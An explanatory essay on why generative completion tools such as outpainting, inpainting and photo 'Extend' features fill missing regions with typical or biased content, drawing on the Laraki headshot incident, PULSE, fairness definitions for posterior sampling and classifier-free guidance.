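# How generative models fill gaps with typical content instead of what the user meant

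## What completion tools do, and what counts as filling a gap wrongly

Completion tools are programs that use a generative model to supply the missing part of an image or text, such as the area beyond the edge of a photograph, the background behind an object the user has erased, or the rest of a half-typed sentence. The part the model supplies is called the *completion*. The model has to invent this part, so it can differ from what the user meant.

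This happened to a picture of Elizabeth Laraki, a product designer who had worked at Google, YouTube and Facebook. In October 2024 she came across an advertisement for Upscale Conf, a conference on AI and user experience where she was due to speak, and noticed that her portrait showed a bra that was not visible in her original photograph. She contacted the host. News18's *'Unbuttoned Blouse, Added Bra'* (2024) reports the host's explanation that the woman who ran the conference's social media needed a taller picture than the square one on the website, and used an AI tool to expand it. According to Mashable's *‘Edited Photo To Unbutton My Blouse’* (2024), a designer had cropped the tall original to a square to suit the website, and the social media employee had only the crop. The tool filled the new strip at the bottom with a blouse that opened lower than the real one and strained at the buttons,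 with a hint of underwear beneath. Readers who compared the two pictures pointed out that the shirt's pockets and the pendant of Laraki's necklace had also disappeared.

The organisers apologised and withdrew the picture. Laraki's post drew more than two million views within about two days, according to NDTV's *Unbuttoned Blouse, Made-Up Bra* (2024), but the case is poorly documented. The press accounts retell Laraki's own posts. *Incident 820* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the tool's developer as unknown and the harm as unintentional. None of these accounts gives the tool's settings, the text of any prompt, or what a second attempt on the same crop would have produced.

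### The tools, and how ordinary they are

Laraki's portrait went through *outpainting*, which extends an image beyond its original borders and which Adobe's Photoshop offers as "generative expand". In *inpainting*, the user marks a region inside the image, such as a passer-by or a scratch, and the model generates new pixels there that blend with the surroundings. In *instruction-based editing*, the user writes a request ("make it evening") instead of marking a region, and the model returns a changed image. Parts the user didn't mention may have changed too. For text, autocomplete continues what someone has begun to type, and code infilling generates the lines between the code above and below a programmer's cursor.

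All of these start from something the user already has, whereas in generation from text alone only the prompt constrains the picture. Direct tests of inpainting are few and small, and many studies instead look at pictures generated from a short prompt. Their findings may not carry over to inpainting, because a tendency that appears when a model draws a whole person from one word may weaken or vanish when half the person is already in the picture.

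By late 2026 image completion is a standard phone feature. Apple (2026) announced three such tools on 8 June for the Photos app in iOS 27, the iPhone's operating system, and released the software to the public on 14 September. Clean Up removes an object and fills the hole, a form of inpainting. Extend adds space around a subject or fills the empty corners left by straightening a crooked horizon. Spatial Reframing shifts the apparent position of the camera and generates whatever the new viewpoint would uncover. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* puts all three on the same page as the controls for light and colour. Google's Pixel phones have had nearly identical features for several years, according to *Apple’s iPhone Camera App Is Getting an AI Upgrade in iOS 27*. Some completions now happen with hardly any request, as when iOS uses Extend to enlarge a Lock Screen wallpaper that does not quite fit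 the display, according to MacRumors' *What's New in the iOS 27 Photos App*.

Apple has limited how much these tools can make up. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains the goal of iOS 27’s new AI features in Photos* reports an interview in which Jon McCormack, Apple's vice president for camera and photos software, said that Extend enlarges the frame by at most 25% and works only once per photo, so that nobody can keep growing a picture outwards. Allison Johnson (2026), in *Apple’s new AI photo editing tools mostly work, for better and worse*, tried the June test version and found that Extend also seemed to avoid changing people and sometimes extended a photo in only one direction. With limits like these, a crop such as Laraki's might have gained only a narrow band of cloth, or nothing.

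The tools still invent content. In Johnson's tests, Extend put a potted plant on a side table. Given a photo of Apple executives on a stage, one of them mostly hidden, Spatial Reframing put a made-up man in the seat next to Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief. The day after the public release, TechRadar's *iOS 27’s new Spatial Reframing tool puts ‘random dude’ into Redditor’s photo* described a similar result from a user who reframed a picture of a horse and got a stranger in it. The evidence for this case is a single Reddit post, but the user added the useful detail that a tiny bit of a hat had been visible in the original.

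### Context, prior, default, underspecified

Laraki wrote that the AI "believed" women's shirts should be unbuttoned further. A more literal description takes four terms.

The *context* is the visible pixels or existing text that the model receives, plus any instruction. It excludes anything the user knows but has not provided. The staff of Upscale Conf knew that the picture was a professional headshot for a conference, and at least one of them had received the original file. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model was given the original or told what the picture was for. Its context was a square photograph of a woman in a blouse, with an empty strip below it.

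A model's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to possible contents before it takes the context into account. Someone guessing the colour of a wedding dress in a photograph they cannot see will probably say white. A model's prior is like that guess, but it covers everything the model might draw or write. Context shifts the probabilities. If the visible part of the picture shows a red sleeve, white becomes a poor guess for the rest of the dress, however common white dresses are.

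A context is *underspecified* when it is compatible with several materially different completions. Almost any context allows completions that differ in trivial ways, such as the exact fold of a sleeve. Which differences are material depends on the use. An open blouse and a closed one differ materially on a conference advertisement. Underspecification also comes in degrees. T.J. Thomson, who lectures in visual communication at RMIT University in Melbourne, said of a broadcaster's altered picture of the Australian politician Georgie Purcell that Photoshop only has to extend the dress when the shot runs from head to hips, but has to generate far more when the crop stops at the neck or mid-torso. The horse photo falls between these cases. A visible scrap of hat makes it likely that a person stood there, but leaves that person's face, build and clothes almost entirely open.

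Finally, a *default* is the content a model usually supplies when the context does not settle the matter, so a single picture is not enough to identify one. Given the same crop, the tool that altered Laraki's portrait might produce a buttoned blouse nine times out of ten, which would make the employee's result a rare one, or it might open the blouse nearly every time. These possibilities call for different remedies, and the surviving evidence fits both. The missing pockets and pendant raise a milder version of the same question. They probably lay below the crop line, and a plain shirt front is an easy guess, but only repeated runs could show whether the tool would leave them out every time.

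Text works the same way. An email that begins "I hope this message" could continue in many ways, but most people could predict what an autocomplete tool will offer. The writer may have wanted that phrase, or may have been about to write something that nobody else would have written and the tool could not have predicted.

### Four standards for a correct fill

Calling a completion wrong implies a standard it should have met. People who complain about these tools appeal to at least four standards: what was really there, what this user wants, what is statistically typical, and what is fair across groups of people. It is easy to switch between these without noticing. In the interview about iOS 27, McCormack said that nothing in the edited photos had become fake, and also called them "the image that you actually want", as if fidelity to the scene and the user's wishes were one requirement. The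 two often coincide. The Laraki photo helps distinguish the standards because it clearly fails some and only arguably fails others.

One standard for a completion is whether it matches what was really there. Outpainting usually can't be checked this way, because the camera never recorded the area beyond the frame. In this case it did, and the completion got the neckline, the underwear, the pockets and the pendant wrong. But a completion with a modestly buttoned blouse and no pockets would also have failed this strict standard, and two million people probably wouldn't have looked at a post about it. Inaccuracy is part of what went wrong, but it doesn't explain the outrage.

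What the user wanted explains more of why the result was wrong. The user was the employee who ran the tool, and she needed a taller picture that looked like the shorter one. The organisers were embarrassed by the result, so it is fairly clear that nobody there wanted it. Laraki, the person in the picture, had her own interest in how it showed her. In this case she and the employee would both have rejected the result, but a user can want a picture of someone that the person shown would hate.

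Content can only be typical of a particular collection. Visible underwear must be rare among conference headshots. Low necklines could be much more common among all the photographs of women that a model's developers gathered for training, so a completion might be typical of that larger collection but very atypical of the kind of picture the user supplied. Because the tool is unidentified, nobody can say which collection its output resembled. The example still shows that "the model just produced what is statistically likely" is an incomplete defence until someone names the collection.

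Fairness concerns patterns across many outputs, so testing whether the tool treats women worse than men would require portraits of both, cropped at the same height, and many completions of each. A commenter quoted by NDTV made a similar comparison in the image generator Midjourney, changing only "men" to "women" in otherwise identical prompts, and reported that the women were nearly always sexualised. This is the right kind of comparison, but it is an anecdote and concerns images generated from text alone. The AI Incident Database's automatic classification puts the Laraki case under "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation". The two pictures clearly show misrepresentation. It is reasonable to suspect discrimination too, but one altered photograph cannot confirm it.

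The standards apply differently to an empty landscape. Suppose someone widens a beach photo by a few per cent and the tool adds more sand and sky. There is no record of what lay outside the frame to check the addition against. The user wants something unremarkable, the typical fill provides it, and no group of people has a stake in the result. The default works well here, and treating every default as an error would miss why people like these tools. Even *In my opinion Apple is about to take a very dangerous step*, an Amateur Photographer article hostile to Apple's new features, describes Extend as the least problematic of them and not too objectionable in small doses.

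In *Does Adobe Dream of the Moon?*, the photographer Mitchell describes using the generative Remove function in Adobe Camera Raw to erase a faint shadow that sensor dust had left in a sky. The tool replaced the spot with a roundish object resembling a three-quarter moon, and the same thing happened with another photograph from the same shoot. Moons are typical of skies, and the faint smudge around the spot may have made one more likely, though the cause is unknown. But the scene had no moon, and someone removing a blemish doesn't want a new object in its place. Johnson's potted plant is a milder example. It looked convincing and suited the room, but Johnson would have felt weird about posting the photo, knowing that the plant was not real. A user who treats a photo as a memory wants it to be accurate as well as convincing, so a plausible plant disappoints them, though it wouldn't disappoint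 someone preparing a property listing mock-up.

An illustration of "a doctor" for a leaflet depicts no real person, so there is no scene to be faithful to, and typicality and fairness compete directly. If 60% of the doctors in some country are men, a tool that always draws the likeliest doctor will draw a man every time. A tool that samples in proportion will draw a man about 60% of the time, and one built for equal representation will do so about half the time. Each picture from the first tool is defensible on its own, since most doctors in that country are men, but a thousand of them would suggest that women do not practise medicine there. The person making the leaflet may need a woman in her fifties, because that is who works at the clinic, and none of the three policies reliably produces one.

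To say that completion tools supply typical content instead of what the user meant is to judge them by what the user wanted, and unstated wishes are hard to observe. Researchers can compare a fill with a hidden original, or count apparent genders and skin tones over thousands of outputs, so a lot of the available evidence measures truth, typicality or fairness. They still have to infer what users wanted. It is easy to infer that a user didn't want underwear in a conference headshot, but much harder to infer what age they wanted an imaginary doctor to be.

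### Defaults, disobedience and "attribute hallucination"

Suppose the employee at Upscale Conf had typed "blouse fully buttoned" into the expansion tool and received exactly the same picture. That would be *prompt neglect*, where a completion does not show what the text instruction specified, rather than a default, which applies when nobody has given an instruction on the point. A user may be able to fix a bad default by saying more, but in a case of prompt neglect the user has already tried that. The two may still share a cause, if a model's prior is strong enough to override an explicit request.

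Misreading evidence is another error that is similar to filling a gap wrongly. One tester in the forum thread *The new iOS 27 photos reframe feature experience* applied Spatial Reframing to a baseball photo in which a foot stuck out beside Mr. Met, the mascot of the New York Mets, and the tool turned the foot into an entire man. Another poster noticed that the person in the original faced the mascot, while the generated man faced away. The photo didn't show what the man looked like, so the tool had to rely on its defaults for his appearance. But if the poster was right, the photo did establish which way he was facing, and the tool got that wrong for some other reason.

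*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) is a position paper on generating images from text alone, written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Kasaei and Rohban observe that the usual evaluations check whether the things a prompt mentions appear in the image. These checks set a lower bound on performance and miss anything the model adds beyond the prompt. Kasaei and Rohban propose calling these additions hallucinations and sorting them into objects, attributes and relations. If a prompt asks for a bowl of apples and the image also shows oranges in the bowl, the oranges are an object hallucination. If a prompt asks for a man and a dog and the image shows the man walking the dog on a leash, the walking is a relation hallucination.

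*Attribute hallucination* is the category closest to a default. It occurs when a prompt includes an object without giving it explicit attributes, and the image adds an attribute that the prompt does not imply. Examples include a doctor who comes out male and in a white coat, a wedding cake that is always tall, tiered and white, and a child who smiles outdoors in neat clothes. Attribute misalignment is a separate category, in which the model gets a requested detail wrong. This distinction matches the one between a default and prompt neglect.

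Read literally, the definition is far too broad. A picture of a doctor has to show some apparent age, build and colour of clothing, and the word "doctor" implies none of them in particular, so every picture of a doctor would contain attribute hallucinations, even in a carefully balanced set. The paper's examples implicitly narrow the definition to repeated choices. The doctor "may *consistently*" be male, and the cake may *always* be white. These cases are objectionable because the same attribute recurs across images, which a single image cannot show. The notion of a default already includes this repetition. It also covers omissions, which the taxonomy does not. Under the taxonomy, Laraki's open blouse would be an attribute hallucination and the underwear an object hallucination, but the lost pockets would be neither, since no one requested pockets and leaving them out added nothing.

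Carrying the idea over from generation to completion takes one adjustment, which is to replace the prompt with the whole context, because visible pixels imply things as well. The paper gives the example of a prompt for "a horse" that consistently produces a horse with a rider. The stranger in the Redditor's horse photo looks like the same phenomenon until one remembers the hat. Someone was probably standing there, and the picture itself gave the tool a reason to generate a person. (The paper reports no experiments, so its horse, doctor and cake illustrate the categories and say nothing about how often any model behaves this way.)

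### Four premises

The claim that completion tools fill gaps with typical content instead of what the user meant depends on four premises. Any one of them could be false, or true only of some models and some kinds of picture, while the others hold.

1. When the context is weak, the prior decides the completion. The alternative is that small accidents decide it, such as a fold of cloth at the edge of the crop or the random numbers from which an image model starts. If repeated runs on the same crop gave wildly different blouses, there would be no stable default to explain, only a tool that is sometimes unlucky.

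2. The prior comes from the training data. Developers make many choices after the main training, including further training towards pictures that people rate highly and product rules like the one that seems to keep Extend away from people. If those choices dominate, then counting what is in a dataset would be a poor way to predict what a tool will draw.

3. The resulting default departs from what users want. This is false for a great deal of sand and sky. It is most plausible where the missing content is particular to someone, such as a body, a face, the clothes they really had on or the phrase they were about to write, and testing it properly requires some evidence of what users wanted in addition to a count of what the model produced.

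4. Changing the inputs, or retraining the model, does not reliably correct the departure. On the face of it this is the most doubtful of the four. The employee could have asked for the original file, might have got a decent result by typing a few words about the blouse, and could in principle have used a tool that asked a clarifying question before filling anything in. Much turns on how strictly one takes "reliably". An instruction that works nineteen times out of twenty would satisfy a designer who checks each result against the original, and would still let through a large number of bad pictures in a feature that runs on millions of phones, where many of the people using it have no original to check.

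## How a model computes a fill when the context says little

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how a prior and a context combine. For a picture with a gap in it, and perhaps a typed instruction, it gives

p(missing | visible, text) ∝ p(missing) × p(visible, text | missing)

The left-hand side, called the *posterior*, is the probability of a particular fill given everything the model receives. The first factor on the right, p(missing), is the *prior*. The second factor, the *likelihood*, is the probability of seeing these visible pixels and this text if that fill were really there. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get actual probabilities, one multiplies the two factors for every possible fill and divides each product by the sum of all the products.

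Suppose a portrait is cropped at the neck and, for simplicity, that the clothes below the crop are either revealing or formal. In this example, 30% of comparable training images show revealing clothes (all the numbers are invented). If the visible part of the picture is equally probable with either kind of clothing, the likelihoods cancel and the probability of a revealing fill stays at 30%. If the crop also includes a strip of blazer lapel, which is 20 times as probable with formal clothes, the revealing option has a weight of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and the formal option has a weight of 0.7 × 20 = 14. The probability of a revealing fill then falls to 0.3/14.3, or about 2%.

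Evidence can also make the wrong fill more likely. If bare skin at the bottom edge of the crop is twice as likely with revealing clothes as with formal ones, the probability of revealing clothes rises from 30% to 46%. The likelihood ratios of independent cues multiply, so a lapel (20 to 1 for formal clothes) and a phrase that is five times as likely with formal clothes together give 100 to 1, which lowers the original 30% to about 0.4%. Lowering the 30% to below 1% takes evidence of about 42 to 1, more than the lapel alone provides.

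The 30% depends on which collection of images the picture is compared with. The user knows which collection it belongs to, but the model can only infer this from the crop and the text.

Real models approximate the whole posterior instead of storing the two factors separately. An image generator learns this approximation, and a language model computes its own version one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The formula describes how an accurate model would behave, but actual tools can depart from it in how they use the visible pixels and how they turn probabilities into a single picture.

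### How a diffusion model fills a hole

Most current image generators are *diffusion models*. To train one, developers add random noise to photographs, a little to some and a great deal to others, and train a network to predict the noise. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean picture. A network trained in this way can generate a picture from nothing but noise, and with a small change to the procedure it can also fill a hole in an existing one:

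1. The program starts with a canvas of pure random noise.
2. The network predicts the noise in the canvas. From this the program estimates the finished picture and moves the canvas a small step towards it.
3. Outside the hole, the program discards what the network has produced and puts the known pixels back, after adding as much noise to them as the rest of the canvas has at that stage.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until no noise remains.

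*GradPaint* (Grechka, Couairon and Cord, 2023) uses 100 rounds by default. Step 3 replaces the canvas x with M·x + (1 − M)·(noised original), where M is 1 inside the hole and 0 outside it. A variant of the method puts clean known pixels into the estimate of the finished picture, then computes the next canvas from that estimate.

This procedure works with an existing image generator without retraining, but the known pixels affect the hole only indirectly. The network receives them alongside the hole in the next round, but nothing adjusts the pixels inside the hole to agree with them. Noise also obscures the known pixels in the early rounds, when a picture's broad features take shape. Grechka and colleagues observed that pasting methods need many rounds to incorporate the information in the visible part, by which time it is often too late to correct a mismatch.

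In *Towards Coherent Image Inpainting Using Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2023), Zhang, Ji and colleagues hid half of a portrait of a woman with black hair and recorded the model's estimate of the finished picture at six points during denoising. With a pasting method called Blended, the hidden half kept coming out with blond hair. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's training data, CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is associated with women. The visible black hair was very strong evidence of the hidden hair's colour, so under Bayes' rule it should have outweighed any such prior. Blended kept the visible half correct by pasting the known pixels back in, but the prior still largely determined the hidden half.

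Their own method, CoPaint, adjusts the entire noisy canvas, including the part inside the hole. It searches for a canvas that scores well on two terms, which correspond to the two factors in the formula. One keeps the canvas close to ordinary random noise, so the result remains a natural picture, and the other penalises any mismatch between the estimated picture and the known pixels. With CoPaint, the woman's hair came out black on both sides.

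The researchers picked this single portrait to illustrate their point, and nobody has reported how often Blended makes the same mistake over hundreds of attempts. Their ratings from human judges give broader evidence. For portraits with one half hidden, a version of CoPaint beat Blended on coherence by 72 percentage points of the vote, but it beat RePaint by only 12. RePaint is an improved pasting method that repeatedly adds noise back and denoises again. So most of the incoherence came from the crudest form of pasting, and a tool built on a better procedure may produce very little of it.

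Developers can also train a model specifically to fill gaps. They take complete photographs, hide regions at random, and give the network the visible pixels and the mask as extra inputs while it learns to restore what they hid. The model receives the visible pixels free of noise from the first step and learns p(missing | visible) directly. This requires extra training, and the model may do worse on mask shapes the developers didn't include. Grechka and colleagues compared methods on portraits by measuring the perceptual distance between each result and the hidden original, where lower is closer. Palette, a diffusion model trained for inpainting, scored 0.096, while pasting noisy pixels into an ordinary model scored 0.119. GradPaint, which like CoPaint corrects the canvas as it goes and needs no retraining, scored 0.084.

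These improvements help a model use evidence in the visible part that a cruder method would miss, such as the black hair, but they can't add evidence. A model that applied Bayes' rule perfectly to the uninformative crop in the worked example would still produce revealing clothes 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this. For the same version of CoPaint, perceptual distance rose from 0.037 when the mask removed narrow strips of a portrait to 0.180 when it removed half, and to 0.464 with their Expand mask, which leaves only the centre of the picture. Some of that increase is automatic because the model invents more of the scored picture when the hole is larger.

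Both chance and the model's prior shape a completion. Diffusion models depend heavily on the noise they start from, so in any one run the noise largely determines which of the plausible fills appears. Over many runs, the effects of chance average out, and the prior determines how often each kind of fill appears.

### Drawing a sample or taking the likeliest fill

Suppose the posterior for some crop is 70% buttoned blouse and 30% open blouse. As with the doctor in the leaflet, the outcome depends on how the tool picks. If it draws a *sample* each time, a thousand runs will give about 700 buttoned blouses and 300 open ones. If it always takes the most likely option, all thousand will be buttoned, even though the training data and the crop are the same.

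Choosing the most likely option is defensible because it is right more often than sampling. If the hidden clothes are buttoned in 70% of such cases, always choosing a buttoned blouse matches the original 70% of the time. Sampling at those same rates matches it only when the draw and the truth agree, which is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58% of the time. A developer who scores a tool on how often it recovers the truth therefore has an incentive to stop it from ever producing the less common option.

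The majority option is harmless in this example, but it may not be in others. The result also depends on whether the program looks for the most likely *kind* of fill or the most likely single image. Suppose the 70% for buttoned blouses is spread evenly over a hundred designs and the 30% for open ones over only ten. Each buttoned design then has a probability of 0.7% and each open one 3%, so a search for the most likely single image would always return an open blouse.

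### PULSE and the white Obama

In June 2020 someone fed a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to an online tool called Face Depixelizer and got back a sharp picture of a white man. According to Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*, the input was still recognisable as Obama. The tool ran on PULSE, a super-resolution algorithm from Duke University. Super-resolution is related to inpainting, but it fills in missing fine detail across the whole image instead of a single missing region.

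*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that can enlarge an image of a face from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. It uses StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces that Nvidia trained on photographs from Flickr. Each face that StyleGAN can draw corresponds to a list of numbers. PULSE starts from a random list and changes it in 100 small steps, looking for a face that matches the user's input when shrunk to the same size. Menon and colleagues acknowledged that many different faces shrink to the same few pixels, and showed several such faces for one input. A dark patch in a grid that coarse might be skin or shadow, so the likelihood doesn't determine many features of the face, including race. People who recognised Obama were using knowledge of his face that the pixels didn't contain.

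The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) reports that pixelated pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came back looking white. PULSE's creators acknowledged the pattern and thought StyleGAN's training data was the likely cause. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, also pointed to biased data. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed PULSE's search. He used the same StyleGAN and the same pixelated Obama but started from different random points, and got more varied faces, including more that were not white. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, objected that the researchers had released the method without checking how it treated people of colour.

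In a revised version of the paper, Menon and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes. They saw no effect from relaxing the limits on which StyleGAN faces the search could reach. They also saw none from running the search from many random starting points, which is hard to reconcile with Klingemann's pictures. They then checked whether PULSE more often failed to find a matching face for some groups. It found one for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino or Hispanic faces, and they judged these differences too small to be the main cause. The remaining candidate was StyleGAN itself, and they cite an analysis by Salminen and colleagues that classified 72.6% of the faces it generates as white and 10.1% as Black.

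A prior of 73% white faces would not by itself turn nearly every ambiguous input white. Even if the input carried no information, sampling faces in proportion to their probability would produce someone who isn't white about a quarter of the time. PULSE's search does not ensure that faces appear in proportion to their posterior probability, so Klingemann had a point about the method even if the data was skewed as LeCun said.

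A controlled experiment with pictures of cats and dogs supports both of them. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats. They shrank pictures of 500 dogs and 125 cats to 8 by 8 pixels and had PULSE restore them. PULSE turned 101 of the 125 cats into dogs, but only 10 of the 500 dogs into cats. When they trained a generator on 80% cats instead and reversed the test set to match, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats. So the training data determined which animal PULSE replaced more often. PULSE's search also exaggerated the imbalance, because in the first experiment cats made up 20% of the inputs but only about 5% of the outputs. When Jalal and colleagues drew samples from the posterior instead, cats made up about 18% of the outputs.

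They also show with a short calculation why a method that aims for accuracy does this. Suppose the prior is 80% dogs, and a cat is only twice as likely as a dog to produce even the most cat-like blur. The probability of a dog is then at least 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds, for every blur, so a program that always picks the more likely animal will never draw a cat.

### When sampling represents groups in proportion

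"Fair" can mean several things here, and Jalal and colleagues define four conditions. In these conditions, x is the true image, y is the degraded version the program receives, x̂ is the program's reconstruction, and c and d are groups such as cats and dogs.

- *Representation demographic parity* requires that Pr(x̂ ∈ c | x ∈ c) be the same for every group. A cat is as likely to come out as a cat as a dog is to come out as a dog.
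- *Proportional representation* requires that Pr(x̂ ∈ c) = Pr(x ∈ c). If 20% of the inputs are cats, then 20% of the outputs are cats, though they may not be the same ones.
- *Conditional proportional representation* requires that Pr(x̂ ∈ c | y) = Pr(x ∈ c | y) for every y. The proportions have to come out right among all the images that could have produced this particular blur.
- *Symmetric pairwise error* requires that Pr(x̂ ∈ c, x ∈ d) = Pr(x̂ ∈ d, x ∈ c) for every pair of groups. As many cats turn into dogs as dogs into cats.

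The conditional version implies symmetric error, which implies proportional representation. In their central theorem, Jalal and colleagues prove that *posterior sampling*, which draws the output at random from p(x | y), is the only algorithm that achieves conditional proportional representation *obliviously*. This means it does so for every possible way of dividing images into groups, without anyone having to specify the groups. A draw from the posterior lands in any group with that group's posterior probability. Conversely, a method that matches those probabilities for every possible group must be drawing from the posterior.

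The theorem rules out any program that always returns the same fill for the same input. Jalal and colleagues see the required randomness as an advantage, since a user who gets an unsuitable face can run the tool again until one fits. Being able to rerun it is little help to someone who doesn't look closely at the first result.

Obliviousness matters because racial categories have no agreed boundaries. Demographic parity can't be achieved obliviously unless reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a program has equal success rates for white and Asian faces, and we also want equal rates for white, South Asian and East Asian faces. Turning a South Asian face into an East Asian one counts as a success under the first grouping but a failure under the second. The success rate for Asian faces as a whole must therefore be higher than the rates for the two subgroups, so all three can't equal the rate for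 white faces.

Parity also conflicts with proportional representation whenever one group is a majority and the input can't perfectly distinguish it from the rest. If the input carries no information and the program outputs 20% cats, as proportional representation requires, then it gets 20% of the cats right and 80% of the dogs. To have equal success rates, it would need to output cats half the time, which would greatly overstate how many there are. The experiment came close to the 20% and 80% figures when the researchers reduced each picture to a single pixel. Posterior sampling then got 102 of the 125 cats wrong and 106 of the 500 dogs. The counts are almost equal, as symmetric error requires, but the error rates are 82% and 21%.

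A developer who prefers parity can get it by reweighting the groups. Jalal and colleagues prove that, for any fixed division into groups, some set of weights makes posterior sampling satisfy parity. With two groups, the weights are one half each. Someone must choose the groups in advance, which posterior sampling without reweighting doesn't require. The choice between parity and proportional representation is as much moral as technical. Proportional representation treats individuals alike and so leaves members of a minority with a higher error rate. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the view that historically oppressed groups deserve particular attention.

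The guarantee also assumes that the model's prior matches the people who use the tool. In the animal experiments, the researchers ensured a match by giving each test set the same mix of cats and dogs as the training data. A face generator whose prior is 73% white, used in a country where 20% of people are white, would draw far too many white faces even if it sampled correctly from that prior. Even with the right prior, proportional representation applies only across a group, so a person whose appearance has a posterior probability of 30% will get a picture that looks like them in three runs out of ten on average.

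### Guidance

Text-driven image tools usually apply *guidance*, a setting that makes outputs fit the prompt more strongly than plain samples from the model's posterior would. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes the most common form, *classifier-free guidance*, as the standard technique for controlling how strongly a condition affects the output.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the method. During training, the program deletes the prompt (or class label) from a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. When generating, the program computes both predictions at every step and combines them:

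ε̃ = (1 + w) × ε(with prompt) − w × ε(without prompt)

When w = 0, this is ordinary generation. When w is positive, the program starts from the prediction made with the prompt and moves further away from the prediction made without it. Some papers use γ = 1 + w instead, so no extra guidance is γ = 1 in their notation and w = 0 in Ho and Salimans's.

In an idealised model, this is the same as sampling from

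p(image) × p(prompt | image)^(1 + w)

so guidance raises the likelihood of the prompt to a power and leaves the prior alone. Suppose a model finds men and women equally probable before it receives any prompt, and the prompt "a doctor" is likelier with a picture of a man in the ratio 7:3. Ordinary sampling gives 70% men. With w = 2 the likelihood ratio becomes 7³ to 3³, or 343:27, and the split becomes about 93:7. Guidance has turned an association between a word and a gender into something close to a rule.

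The same arithmetic can also work in the user's favour. In the portrait example, the prior for revealing clothes was 30%. If the user adds a prompt such as "professional headshot" that is five times as likely with formal clothes, ordinary sampling lowers the 30% to about 8%, and guidance with w = 2 lowers it to about 0.3%. If the user types nothing, the predictions with and without a prompt are identical, and the formula returns them unchanged. Guidance of this kind then can't cause a bad fill unless the tool adds a hidden prompt of its own or also strengthens the influence of the visible pixels.

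In practice, guidance does not follow the idealised formula. Ho and Salimans warned that their combined prediction does not in general correspond to any true likelihood. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved that guidance misses the intended distribution even when both predictions are perfect. The formula holds for clean images, but the program combines the predictions at every level of noise, and sharpening a blurred distribution gives a different result from blurring a sharpened one.

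Chidambaram and colleagues' simplest example has two classes of images that don't overlap. As guidance increases, the samples become less varied and crowd towards the edge of the chosen class that is farthest from the other class. Raising the likelihood to a power wouldn't cause this, because every image in the chosen class has the same likelihood. They also showed that small errors in a model's predictions, combined with strong enough guidance, can push outputs outside the range of real images, which is consistent with the distorted pictures that users get at very high settings. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found the same mismatch between guidance and raising the likelihood to a power in small worked cases for models that generate by filling in hidden symbols.

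*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most telling result on defaults. The researchers looked for prompts that leave some feature open, such as whether an animal faces left or right or what colour a flower is, and where the model splits nearly evenly without extra guidance. They generated pictures from the same 512 starting noises with FLUX-Klein-9B, an image generator, at increasing levels of guidance. The splits became lopsided, although the idealised formula gives no reason to expect an even split to move if the prompt has no bearing on the feature.

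Pfrommer and colleagues could also predict which option guidance would make more common. Their theory describes the images that fit a prompt as several clusters, and the images generated without the prompt as one broad cloud. Under these assumptions, guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each cluster from the cloud. It also shifts probability towards one central picture, the one the model would generate if the starting noise were zero. In the experiments, they approximated this picture by removing the coarse structure from the starting noise, and guidance increased the share of images with the option it showed. A guided model therefore tends to favour a particular picture for each prompt, even on details where its own probabilities are balanced.

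In the theory, the pull towards the central picture is bounded, and in the experiments the losing option still appeared at high guidance. The theory also assumes that the cloud and the clusters all have the same spread, which the paper calls unrealistic. The tests generated whole pictures from prompts or class labels. None of these studies measured what guidance does to a fill when half of the picture is already fixed. The visible pixels might preserve the balance between the options, or the balance might shift as much as it does when the model generates a whole picture.

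Turning guidance down isn't always possible. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that developers routinely *distil* guided models, which means training a second, faster network to reproduce the guided output. Any skew that guidance introduced then becomes part of the new network's probabilities.

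## Where the default comes from: training data, amplification and later tuning

Guidance can skew a model's output, but the usual, simpler explanation for a default is that the model reproduces its training set. When the model and its training set are both public, researchers can check this by counting.

### Counting what the training set contains

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, did this for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator trained on LAION-2B-en, a collection of 2.32 billion images with English captions from the web. The collection's creators had labelled potentially inappropriate images but left them in, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained on them. For each of 50 countries, the researchers retrieved the 100 images closest to a phrase such as "japanese body". They measured closeness with CLIP, a model that converts images and text into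 lists of numbers, which are similar when an image and a text match. For Japan, over 90% of the images were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across all 50 countries. Indonesia, Thailand and India were also among the top five.

They then used the same phrases as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated 100 images per country, and ran a classifier that detects exposed genitals. It flagged over 75% of the images for Japan, again the highest share, and the average across countries was 35%. Prompts for "u.s. american" bodies tended to produce charts comparing average figures instead.

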